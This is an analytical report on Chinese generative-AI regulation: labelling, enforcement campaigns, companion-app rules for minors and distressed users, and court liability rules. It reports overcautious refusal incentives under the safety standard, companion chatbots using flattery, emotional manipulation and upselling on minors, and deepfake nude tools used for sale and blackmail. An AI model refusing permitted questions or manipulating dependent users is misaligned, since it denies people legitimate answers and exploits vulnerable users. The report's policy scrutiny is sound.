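| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In each case the platform must also write its own name or code and a content number into the metadata so that investigators can trace the file. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling documents.

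Providers may make an exception for users who ask for output without a visible label, such as advertising studios. The user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep logs identifying the user for at least six months. The Measures set no penalties of their own and refer breaches to other laws.

The hidden label is easy to lose, since a screenshot of a picture does not carry the original metadata. The platform must then look for traces of AI, and the tools for this are unreliable. Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues at Renmin University's law school in Beijing review the evidence in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026), a report on generative AI and the governance of online content. They find that detectors can mistake human work for AI work when the styles are similar, and often miss AI text that a person has edited. In their view, the results are not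 certain enough to serve as legal proof. People do little better. In one experiment they cite, participants correctly told AI images from real ones only about 62% of the time.

A photographer may therefore find a genuine picture labelled as suspected AI, and the Labelling Measures contain no appeal procedure. Yang Dong and colleagues propose a right to object and then go to court, with compensation if the platform was at fault. They also propose a public service where anyone could check a file for known watermarks. These proposals seem sensible, particularly the right to object, because a false label can damage a news photographer's reputation.

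### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC enforces the content rules mostly through campaigns, in which local offices and large platforms search for violations over several months. The first campaign against the misuse of AI began in April 2025, and the CAC published totals for the campaign's opening phase that June. The 2026 totals come from 新华网 and from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

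| Period | Products or sites dealt with | Items removed | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | More than 3,500 AI products | More than 960,000 | More than 3,700 |
| First phase, 2026 (April to early July) | More than 14,000 AI products | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| Reported on 2 September 2026 | More than 2,400 websites and apps | More than 5.61 million | More than 49,000 |

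The September figures probably cover only the second phase, since two of them are lower than the July totals. The change in the figures fits a change of target. The first phase focused on AI products, and also removed nine open datasets and took 1,300 AI-related goods off sale. The second phase concentrated on fake news, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, which led inspectors to individual accounts.

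Companies changed their systems during the campaign. Zhipu, a model developer, built a review model for conversations in which a user's intent changes over several turns, according to 新华网. DeepSeek added checks for manipulated samples to its data collection. Platforms such as Douyin and Weibo expanded their databases of altered faces and cloned voices, Xinhua reports. The CAC also publicised penalties against accounts that impersonated public figures, and against AI agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue.

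The totals are poor evidence of whether models have become safer. They combine what models generated with what people posted, and the CAC did not report how many removals were mistaken. Larger totals could mean more illegal content, more searching for it or a broader definition of what is illegal.

Authorities also punish users directly. In March 2025, a man surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story that a star had gambled away a fortune abroad. The story spread widely, and police gave him eight days' administrative detention, according to Geopolitechs. *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (Stan, 2026) reports that draft rules published by the CAC in July 2026 would give platforms heavy duties to detect and log abuse, including abuse that uses AI.

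### "Undressing" tools

In late July 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV's *普通生活照被生成不雅照 起底“AI脱衣”黑色产业链* (2026) reported on software that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Its main case, from prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district, concerned a man surnamed Zhang, who ran chat groups on a foreign platform from August 2023. The first group had 27,000 members. Zhang took a foreign company's open-source image model, trained it further on selected keywords and sold it with tutorials and sample prompts. The price rose from about 60 yuan in 2023 to 168 yuan in 2025. Several thousand people bought the package, and Zhang made more than 100,000 yuan before police arrested him in June 2025. A court convicted him of illegally using information networks, according to 3DM's *央视曝光AI造黄黑产 群内上千人买168元AI脱衣软件* (2026).

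Buyers of such tools can sell the images they make. In an earlier case in the same CCTV report, a technician sold nearly 7,000 fake nudes at 1.5 yuan each to 351 customers, some of whom wanted pictures of students, teachers or female colleagues. In March 2026, police in Nanyang, in Henan province, intercepted 280 letters in which a gang tried to blackmail bank employees with fake images.

These cases lie largely outside the system of tests and labels, because that system depends on an identifiable provider that files its model, keeps its filters running and marks its output. Once a customer runs an altered open-source model on a private computer, nobody screens the prompts or adds the metadata. The platforms that carry the advertisements and the pictures can still act, and CCTV's reporters easily found tutorials on Chinese social networks. The state has to use criminal law against the sellers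 and the blackmailers.

### Over-refusal and censorship

Abiri and Huang predicted that flat bans would lead providers to refuse too much. The standard partly addresses this criticism by limiting needless refusals to 5%. Its main text goes further and requires models to answer every question unless it is obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal or unhealthy content.

The financial incentives still favour refusal. A banned answer can bring a large fine or suspension, while a needless refusal after launch normally loses the provider only some customer goodwill. The provider also writes the test questions. If it lists a question about a political protest among those the model should refuse, each refusal raises its score. The 5% limit can therefore catch a model that refuses all questions about Chinese history, but not one that refuses only questions on subjects the authorities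 dislike. The standard does not require providers to publish their refusal rates.

CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a companion draft on training data, makes the political criticism more directly. It says the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China, as well as physical safety and preventing disinformation. That comment is about a draft, but the final standard on generative AI services also lists harm to the national image alongside terrorism.

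When officials presented the Labelling Measures, they argued that AI had made synthetic content easier to produce, which had led to misinformation and damaged the online environment (Chen and Cui, 2025, *New Regulation on AI-generated Content*). They also want labels to clarify providers' responsibilities. Geopolitechs describes recent fakes that support the concerns about misinformation, including an AI picture of a child under rubble that circulated after the January 2025 earthquake in Tibet, and cloned-voice videos of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, that drew more than 120 million views.

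The official reasons are convincing for labels and for bans on impersonation, fraud and fake nudes. They are much weaker for restricting political content, because preventing deception does not require banning a true statement that embarrasses the government. A narrower list could drop the ban on harming the national image and keep nearly all the protection for individuals, but no official proposal does this.

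### Gaps that Chinese scholars see

Yang Dong and colleagues are concerned that the rules treat generative AI providers like older kinds of company, though they do not question the political bans. Chinese law has traditionally held content services responsible for what they publish, while technical services are normally liable only if they knew or should have known of a problem and did not act. Yang and colleagues think a generative AI provider falls between the two. Most platform rules also work after something is posted, by finding the person who posted it and removing the post. A model can produce thousands of bad outputs quickly, and it is hard to trace why.

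One proposal would create a separate legal category for generative AI providers, with duties that depend on how much each company controls. A company that trained its own model would have demanding duties over data and training. A company that retrained someone else's model would answer mainly for the retraining. A company that only calls another company's model cannot change the training, but it can supervise users if it serves the public directly. A supplier that offers its model through a programming interface can hardly do that.

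This is more precise than Article 9 of the Interim Measures, which treats them all as content producers, and would improve on the standard, which sets the same marks for every service provider. Companies could escape duties by buying in a poor model, so even the lightest category should include a duty to choose and test the model with care.

The report also proposes that providers keep generation logs, prompts and outputs, and that the law presume fault if they refuse to disclose them. These records would help a victim show whether the user or the model introduced the harmful element. But they would be a large store of private conversations, and Article 11 of the Interim Measures bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. A short retention period, extended when someone complains, would reduce this conflict.

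## What extra duties protect minors and emotionally dependent users?

Content filters check one answer at a time, so they do little to protect users of companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend, relative or lover. These users can become dependent over months of answers that are each harmless. China addresses dependence through its general rules on children's internet use and, since 15 July 2026, through the Human-like Interaction Measures, which also protect adults.

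In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. Nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). The survey cannot show whether AI made these children withdrawn or they were already withdrawn when they turned to it.

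### The general rules on children online

The Law on the Protection of Minors covers everyone under 18. Its internet chapter, in force since June 2021, bars companies from offering minors products or services that induce addiction. Companies that run games, live streams, video sites or social networks must also build in controls on how long minors use them, which functions they can use and how much they spend. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to ten times its unlawful gains if those reach 1 million yuan.

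The State Council's Regulations on the Protection of Minors Online, in force since January 2024, require such companies to offer a minor mode, a restricted version of the service with limits on hours, functions and content. They also require publishers to put a warning in front of legal material that may lead children to copy dangerous acts, fall into extreme emotions or pick up bad habits, and they ban anyone from pushing it to children in products made for them. Separate rules from 2026 classify this material. A CAC notice of 20 July 2026 that applies them lists bad conduct, bad values, misuse of minors' images and breaches of minors' privacy.

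The Interim Measures' clause on dependence protects only minors, although the April 2023 draft covered all users. That left adults with little protection beyond the general ban on addictive algorithms in the Recommendation Algorithms Provisions. None of these texts explains how a chatbot company should find out whether a user is a child, or what it should do when a user is in distress.

### Which companion services the new rules cover

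The CAC and four other bodies issued the 32-article Human-like Interaction Measures on 10 April 2026 (full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). The Measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and conversational style, and that offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Customer-service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, and study or research tools are not covered unless they involve such interaction.

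The Measures can therefore apply to a general chatbot when it remembers a user's troubles and asks about them every evening, but not when it explains fractions. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, calls continuity the key to distinguishing such cases in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University, in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), points to long-term memory and a fixed persona as features that produce this continuity.

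Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had both features in the "agents" that users could build, and all three closed the function by 15 July. Zhang thinks the companies feared that a work tool would become a companion, and that they had too many agents to check one by one. The Measures did not require the closure, since adults may still have an AI partner. The closures hurt users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend.

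Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover foreign services. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers this unlikely because the Measures do not mention offshore providers. Han Kun, commenting on the draft, thought the wording could cover a service supplied from abroad to users in China. The scope clause is based on where the public is, which favours Han Kun's reading. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the CAC can already have foreign services blocked under the Interim Measures.

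It is also unclear who counts as the provider, because the final version dropped the draft's definition. If company B runs a companion app on company A's model, B plainly has the duties, but A may have some too. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticises this gap and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Crisis duties would suit B, which knows its users, while A is better placed to train the model not to encourage self-harm.

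### Recognising a minor and involving the parents

Article 12 requires a service agreement under which users register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 requires providers to take effective measures to identify minors while protecting privacy, but does not prescribe a method, such as an identity number or a face scan. Once a provider identifies a minor, it must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures under national rules. It must also offer an appeal, which matters to adults wrongly identified as minors.

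Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another "virtual intimate relationship", even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian to use any other human-like service, but a 15-year-old may talk to a simulated historical figure without it.

The Measures do not specify whether a virtual best friend counts as an intimate relationship. Some companies seem to assume it does not, since at least one companion app offers friendship stories in its minor mode. The ban may therefore miss part of the problem, because a lonely teenager can depend on a simulated friend as much as on a simulated boyfriend.

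Minor mode must include time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. A summary is a reasonable compromise, because a teenager who knew a parent could read every message would have a strong reason to open a secret account.

### Reminders, dependence and crisis

Providers must make clear to users of every age that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch the time. Article 18 applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins list it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. Providers must also show users with such signs a pop-up or similar notice that AI generated the conversation.

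Article 10 of the Measures forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to addict users, control their psychology or replace human contact. Article 8 bans excessive flattery that induces dependence and damages real relationships, and emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, so a character may not plead with the user to stay. Han Kun sees inducement through human likeness as the core risk that the Measures address, and these clauses support that view.

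When a provider finds a user in an extreme emotional state, its chatbot must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows a danger to life such as self-harm or suicide, the provider must also intervene, for instance by offering help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

### A message at midnight

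A 15-year-old girl has registered on a companion app using her real age. At midnight she writes that she cut herself last night and wants to do it again.

Before the girl wrote her message, the provider already had a duty to put her in minor mode, keep every boyfriend character away from her and record a guardian's number. The Measures set no night curfew, but some apps lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and on such an app she could not send the message. The lock-out protects her sleep but also keeps anyone from learning of the danger, so a careful provider would show a helpline number on the locked screen.

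If the app is open, the system must recognise that the message expresses more than sadness. The reply must not encourage, glorify or hint at self-harm. It should calm her, urge her to seek help and offer concrete support, such as a crisis line. Because she has clearly described self-harm, the provider must also promptly contact her parent or emergency contact.

The Measures do not require a person to read the conversation or join it. They do not define "promptly" or state whether a text message to a sleeping mother is enough. They also do not address cases where a parent causes the distress, though the words "guardian or emergency contact" let the provider call an aunt instead, if the girl listed one. Afterwards the provider keeps its logs, and its next safety assessment must cover how it identifies and responds to such cases.

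A girl has less protection if she registered with her mother's identity number. The system then classifies her as a woman in her forties and may offer her an AI boyfriend. The crisis duty still applies, because it protects adults too, but she may have chosen an emergency contact number that nobody would answer.

### Conversations, safety assessments and older users

Companion apps collect unusually intimate records. Users may copy and delete their chat history, and a provider may pass it to a third party only with the user's explicit consent or where a statute provides otherwise. The provider needs separate consent to train a model on conversations that are sensitive personal information, which under the Personal Information Protection Law includes health data and all data about children under 14. It would therefore need separate consent to train on the girl's message about cutting herself,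 but probably not on her complaints about a teacher.

A provider must assess the safety of a human-like service or function and send a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches or adds one. It must do so again after a major technical change, when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, or when a risk to national security or the public interest appears. The assessment covers training data, crisis handling, hours of use, users' ages, complaints, and the protection of minors and older people. The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year and may inspect the company. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing.

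Older users get lighter protections. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The duty to step in when a user is losing a large sum may help them more, for example when an older user tells a chatbot about a fraud before telling anyone else.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 was stricter on many points.

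| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction only, with a list of exclusions |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No specific ban | Banned for everyone under 18 |
| Guardian's consent | All minors, for emotional companionship | Under 14, for other human-like services |
| Switch to minor mode | Suspected minors | Users identified as minors |
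| User states a plan for suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes; no person required |
| Emergency details at registration | Minors and older users | All users |
| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
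| Serious safety risks | Act, keep records and report to the authorities | Act and keep records |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC tightened the rules on children with AI lovers, which worried the public most, and relaxed many of the requirements that would have cost companies money every day. The narrower scope addresses Han Kun's January 2026 objection that "emotional interaction" needed a clearer definition. Removing the word "suspected" looks like a small loss, but companies now have less reason to act when they doubt a user's age.

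The most serious retreat from the draft is the removal of the human takeover requirement. That requirement would have meant having trained staff available at all hours, which small companies could hardly afford. Without it, a user may get replies only from a model that has misinterpreted their distress. The draft rule was itself too narrow, because it applied only when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and people in danger often speak indirectly. The final version's trigger, a clear sign of danger, is somewhat broader.

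The case for removing the ban on imitating older people's relatives is stronger. A widower may find comfort in a simulated daughter, and the Measures encourage companionship for the elderly. But a character that talks like his daughter could also easily persuade him to buy things. The remaining safeguard is the ban on emotional manipulation, and a regulator would have to prove that manipulation occurred.

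### How large the penalties are

Under Article 30, as under the penalty clause of the Interim Measures, the authorities first apply any wider laws that cover the breach. If no such law applies, they issue a warning or order the provider to correct the breach. Unlike that clause, Article 30 adds fines. The authorities can also have the provider suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach has endangered life or health and caused harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

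The maximum fine looks small when someone has died, but the CAC could hardly have set it higher, because the State Council caps fines in departmental rules at 200,000 yuan even in cases like these. When minors are harmed, providers have more to fear from the fines in the Law on the Protection of Minors. Criminal law applies separately, as the prosecution over the companion app Alien Chat showed.

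### Can the apps tell who is a child?

Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) tested eight companion apps a month after the Measures took effect. On six, a tester could dismiss the minor-mode notice with one tap and continue as an adult. The other two required a name and identity number but no face check. The report also mentions apps where the lowest age a user could enter was 18.

Minor mode also had gaps. When a tester on one app posed as the lover of a "genius inventor" character, the character played along and called the tester "husband". The app suggested paid features three times over 11 exchanges.

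The same report describes Zhou Qi, a girl in her last year of junior high school who has used one app for two years and nine months. She has four accounts, three of them adult accounts opened with her father's, mother's and sister's identity numbers. She chats for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and has spent nearly 300 yuan, which her parents do not know.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find the clauses on minors extremely difficult to carry out. A face scan at login would stop Zhou Qi's method, but it would also make every adult give biometric data to a company that holds their most private conversations. Face scans are not secure either. In its July notice, the CAC complained of sellers who use AI face-swapping to teach minors to beat such checks. China's national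 online identity service, in operation since July 2025, confirms a person's identity without giving the app their identity number, but it moves the privacy risk from the company to the state.

Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University suggests in China National Radio's *整治AI毒动画、炒作网红儿童等乱象* (2026) that minor mode should be the default rather than an option. This is a better idea than more pop-ups because children would be protected without doing anything, and adults who wanted the full service would have to prove their age only once. It would still not stop a child with a parent's identity card.

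### Can they recognise distress?

Zhang Linghan considers the threshold for intervention the hardest part of the Measures, which give no numerical test for when a user is addicted or an emotion has become extreme. Companies therefore do not know when they must act.

Identifying users in danger is harder because they are rare. In a hypothetical app with 100,000 monthly users, 100 are in real danger. The app's detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 90 people in danger and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. If the company contacted a parent after every alarm, it would reveal the private thoughts of hundreds of people who were quoting a song or writing a story. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some of the 90.

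Human review of the alarms would be the obvious remedy, but the final text no longer requires it even in the gravest cases. Dong and Wang criticise the Measures for defining vulnerable users by age alone, which leaves a depressed 30-year-old without special protection until a crisis is visible. They would add a user's mental state as a criterion. That would direct help better, but the app would have to collect or infer health data about every user.

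### How much the providers decide for themselves

Most of the central duties depend on words such as "effective", "necessary" and "promptly", so a company that shows every pop-up can argue that it has complied. In the People's Daily article, Yao Rong of East China Normal University argues that compliance also depends on whether the product's design draws users into constant interaction and whether the company acted effectively once it found a risk.

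Yao's point matters because of how these apps make money. One app in the Beijing News test offers a "heartbeat mode" that promises more romantic tension. It is free five times a day, and each further use costs two units of the app's currency, worth about 0.01 yuan per unit, so the company earns more as a user becomes more attached. The Measures ban services from making addiction a goal but don't restrict such pricing, and a regulator would need internal documents or usage data to prove that a company had that goal.

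Technical standards could narrow the discretion. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that more detailed supervision and supporting standards were still needed (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). A useful standard would set a maximum time for contacting a guardian and a minimum detection rate on a shared set of test conversations.

### Enforcement since July 2026

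Some companies changed their apps before the Measures took effect. Southern Metropolis Daily found sexualised characters and a skippable youth mode on several apps in April and May. The CAC office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district then had one of them, EchoMe, taken down for correction, and it was still unavailable in app stores on 21 July. Another, MoMood, suspended its service in May. By mid-July it required a guardian's details from minors and offered them only English practice and emotional counselling.

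Others changed less. After 15 July the newspaper's reporters went back to an app called 喵呜小手机. It had added identity checks, but they still found many sexualised characters on it, including a 16-year-old girl.

On 20 July the CAC opened a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets include AI characters with suggestive or vulgar output, and in the second phase inspectors were to examine how apps check users who enter or leave minor mode. A separate campaign against AI abuses also covers harm to minors. Since July, regulators have mostly publicised inspections, removals and orders to correct. Fines under Article 30 would be stronger evidence that the vague duties have force, because the authorities would have to explain which measure was inadequate.

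### Does a breach give the family a claim?

The Measures create no right to compensation. Their chapter on legal responsibility covers only what the authorities may do. The draft listed the Civil Code first among its legal bases. The final text omits it, but this changes little because the Code applies anyway. The Law on the Protection of Minors provides that anyone who infringes minors' rights under it and causes damage bears civil liability "in accordance with law", which refers back to the Civil Code.

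Suits like those American families have brought over teenagers' use of chatbots would therefore normally fall under fault liability in China. The Measures would help plaintiffs most in proving fault. A company that had no means of detecting a crisis, or that saw a clear message about one and contacted nobody, would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Causation is harder to prove, because a teenager's distress usually has several causes. The chat history would be the main evidence, and if the child has died, the Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives consult and copy it for their own legitimate interests.

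Claims for money that a child has spent are simpler. Under the Civil Code, a child aged eight or over needs a guardian's approval for a purchase that does not suit the child's age and understanding, so parents can refuse it and ask for the money back. Zhou Qi's parents would first have to show that their daughter, not they, had used the accounts in their names. Where many children are affected, prosecutors can bring a public-interest suit against the company under the Law on the Protection of Minors, which spares each family the cost of suing alone.

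## What must an injured person prove to win damages from a provider?

Families who sue over a chatbot's messages to a child must, like any other claimant, prove fault, harm and a causal link under the default rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code. In other cases, fault is usually the hardest of the three to prove because the provider holds the records.

A claimant who only wants the output to stop has less to prove. Article 1167 lets people whose safety or property is in danger ask a court to order the infringer to stop, and Chinese lawyers generally read it as not requiring fault. The disputes below are therefore mostly about damages.

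### Online services and defective products in the Civil Code

Articles 1194 to 1197 apply fault liability to the internet. Under Article 1194, users and online services are liable for infringements they themselves commit through a network. The other three articles cover services that carry someone else's infringement.

Article 1195 sets out the rule of notice and necessary measures, which lawyers also call the "safe harbour". The injured person sends the service preliminary evidence of the infringement and proof of identity. The service must promptly forward the notice to the user who posted the material and take suitable measures, such as deleting or blocking it. If it fails to do so promptly, it is jointly liable with the user for the additional harm caused by the delay, and the injured person can recover that full amount from either of them. Anyone who sends a mistaken notice is liable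 for the damage it causes. Under Article 1196, the user can reply that the post is lawful, and the service must then restore it unless the complainant goes to the authorities or to court within a reasonable time.

Under Article 1197, a service provider is jointly liable with a user if it knew or should have known that the user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing, even if no one had notified it. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule because it applies when the infringement was too obvious to miss.

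Suppose a user posts a forged photograph on a forum on Monday. The victim complains on Wednesday, and the forum could delete the picture on Thursday but waits until the following Monday. Under Article 1195, the forum shares liability for the harm done from Thursday onwards. If its moderators had seen the picture on the first Monday and recognised it as a forgery, Article 1197 would extend its liability back to that day.

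Under the product liability rules in Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Civil Code, a victim can sue either the manufacturer or the seller of a defective product without proving fault, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to property other than the product itself. The manufacturer is not liable under that law if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. If a manufacturer knowingly sells a defective product that kills someone or seriously damages their health, the victim's side can also claim punitive damages under Article 1207 of the Civil Code.

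### The legal force of the Supreme Court Opinions

None of these articles mentions generative AI. Until September 2026, each court had to decide for itself which ones applied, and the results differed. The Supreme People's Court then published the Supreme Court Opinions, with an explanation, in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The Opinions took effect the same day.

The Opinions are guidance, not a judicial interpretation, but Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they carry significant practical authority. A trial judge who departed from them would not break any rule but could expect a higher court to follow them on appeal.

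The court formed a drafting group in 2025. According to Jiang Peishan's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), a report in the court's own newspaper, the group studied decided cases, foreign law and questions submitted by judges. The adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body, then went through the draft line by line.

### Fault as the default

Article 3 of the Opinions directs judges to apply Article 1165 to harm involving AI unless a statute clearly provides for presumed-fault or no-fault liability. According to People's Daily's report on the Opinions (2026), the stated aim is to keep heavy liability from discouraging innovation while the technology and industry are young.

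That reason applies better to start-ups than to the largest providers. Jiang's report puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and its largest companies can insure themselves or absorb losses more easily than the people they injure. The reason will also stop applying as the industry matures.

Article 3 lists the factors judges should weigh in deciding whether someone was at fault and how serious the fault was. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the court.

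| Factor in Article 3 | What a claimant might point to |
|---|---|
| The setting in which people use the AI | The service gives medical advice, not fiction |
| Its degree of autonomy | It acts without asking the user to confirm |
| Transparency of the technology and information | The company never warned users about a known weakness |
| Potential risks and how far they reach | Millions of people use the service |
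| Precautions by the developer and provider, and what was technically possible | Competitors already block this kind of output |
| The user's ability to foresee and control the harm | The prompts show that the user did not seek the harmful answer |

The list of six factors is open-ended and gives none of them a weight. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, says in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the standard for finding fault still needs to become more workable. The criticism is fair, because two judges could use the same factors and reach opposite results. But a fixed checklist would go out of date within months. The factor about technical possibility lets the duty of care rise as safeguards improve, so relying on a filter that was adequate in 2024 may be negligent in 2027.

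Claims about personal data are the main exception to the rule that a person harmed by a chatbot must prove the provider's fault, because the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault. Providers can more easily defend using such data for training. Under Article 6 of the Opinions, training a model on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe anyone's rights if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not clearly refused. A use that significantly affects the person still requires consent.

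The exception and the default can both apply to the same harm. If a chatbot tells a stranger where a woman lives, she would be well advised to plead both breach of privacy, for which she would have to prove the provider was at fault, and unlawful handling of her personal information, for which the provider would have to prove it was not.

### Who has to produce the evidence

The Opinions ease the burden of proof for claimants without reversing it. If a party that controls documents or electronic data refuses without good reason to hand them over, the court may accept the other side's claim about what they contain. In a Beijing News commentary on the Opinions (2026), Cheng Zijiao calls the imbalance of evidence the greatest difficulty in AI disputes, since the developer has the algorithm and the injured person often has no evidence.

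A claimant might assert that a company's test reports had revealed the flaw that injured him. If the company will not produce the reports, the judge can treat the assertion as true. The rule helps less when the company never tested or kept no logs, because it has nothing to withhold. A judge could still count the lack of testing as fault under Article 3. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, notes in *规则转译* (2026) that courts can also collect evidence themselves and call on technical investigators.

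### Notice and necessary measures for generated content

Article 7 of the Opinions adapts the safe harbour to generative AI outputs that violate personality rights, such as reputation and privacy, and distinguishes two situations.

When a model produces infringing content without anyone trying to make it do so, the provider is liable if the injured person notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as ceasing to generate the content. When a user maliciously induces the output, for example with prompts designed to produce it, the user is liable for the harm. If the provider ignores a notice in this second case, the injured person can claim against both under Article 1195.

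The notice needs only preliminary evidence and the person's true identity. Sun points out that it need not include a web address, which makes sense because a chatbot's answer usually has none. The necessary measures also differ, because a forum can delete a post but a provider has to stop its model from producing the same content again. Article 7 mentions blocking the prompts that lead to it.

In the broadcaster CCTV's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained why liability starts at notice. Outputs depend on the training data, the model's parameters and what the user types. A provider cannot know in advance what everyone will type, and the volume is enormous, so the law cannot require it to predict, review and block each infringing output beforehand. Once someone has told it about a particular output, it can and should act.

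This is a convincing argument against checking every answer, but it does not show that a provider can do nothing before a complaint arrives. The national standard on generative AI security already calls for providers to test their models on defamation and breaches of privacy and to filter prompts. A company that skipped all this failed to take feasible precautions, and Article 3 treats precautions as evidence in deciding fault. On the better reading, then, a claimant who sent no notice can still win by proving that the provider's general precautions were poor. But under the heading of Article 7, judges should be cautious in holding providers liable, and some courts will probably reject claims where no notice was sent.

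Jiang reports that members of the adjudication committee wanted judges to curb companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The committee also said that companies cannot profit without bearing responsibility, and that courts may apply the red flag rule of Article 1197 if a provider ignores an obvious infringement. The Opinions contain no separate article on the red flag rule, so its use depends on judges knowing the committee's view.

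Article 1197 is also difficult to apply because it makes a service liable together with a user who infringes someone's rights, and there is no such user when a model invents an accusation by itself. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy or apply Article 1165 directly. Applying Article 1165 seems simpler, since a company that knew of an obvious and recurring falsehood and did nothing about it was plainly careless.

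### What a notice can and cannot achieve

A notice works best when the model repeats the same falsehood about a person with an unusual name, because the provider can filter out that claim or correct the source the model relies on. Filtering a common name such as Zhang Wei, which hundreds of thousands of Chinese people share, would severely disrupt answers about everyone else who has it, and filtering the exact sentence would miss paraphrases. Article 7 requires only "necessary" measures, and the courts will have to decide whether a provider has done enough if it tried a reasonable filter that failed.

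The injured person must also find out about the output that caused the harm. This can be difficult because, unlike a public forum post, a chatbot's answer is shown privately to one user. A job applicant may lose a position because of a chatbot's answer to a recruiter's question about him, and never learn why.

False complaints could also lead providers to remove accurate information. Article 1196 lets the author of a deleted post object, but a chatbot's answer has no author to do so. A businessman could send a notice with misleading evidence to get an accurate report of his fraud conviction removed from a chatbot's answers, and the provider would gain little by resisting. Article 1195 makes people liable for mistaken notices, but the provider or a user would have to sue.

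### Injunctions

Article 8 of the Opinions applies an existing remedy, the personality-rights injunction in Article 997 of the Civil Code. Applicants need evidence that someone is infringing their personality rights, or is about to, and that they will suffer harm that is hard to repair unless a court acts. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. According to Liu Yan's China Youth Daily report (2026), Si said a court can order the user to stop and order both the online platform and the AI provider to take measures.

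Shen Weixing, who heads an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, stresses in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that an order must not go further than necessary. An order to stop one service from producing nude images of one named woman meets that condition, but an order to close its image generator probably would not. Neither order would compensate the woman, so she would still have to claim damages separately and prove fault.

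### When AI counts as a product

According to Sun, the Opinions also place physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars, under product liability. To decide whether such a product is defective, courts consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how far the user controls it. Generative AI mostly outputs information and does not injure anyone's body directly, so it stays under fault liability. Providers owe a higher duty of care when it is used in medicine or finance, but fault liability still applies.

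In driver-assistance cases, if a vehicle's defect and the driver's carelessness combine to cause the same injury, the court lets the victim sue the driver and the manufacturer or seller together under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, as CCTV's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026) reports. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, and Shen adds that they pay equally if nobody can work out the shares.

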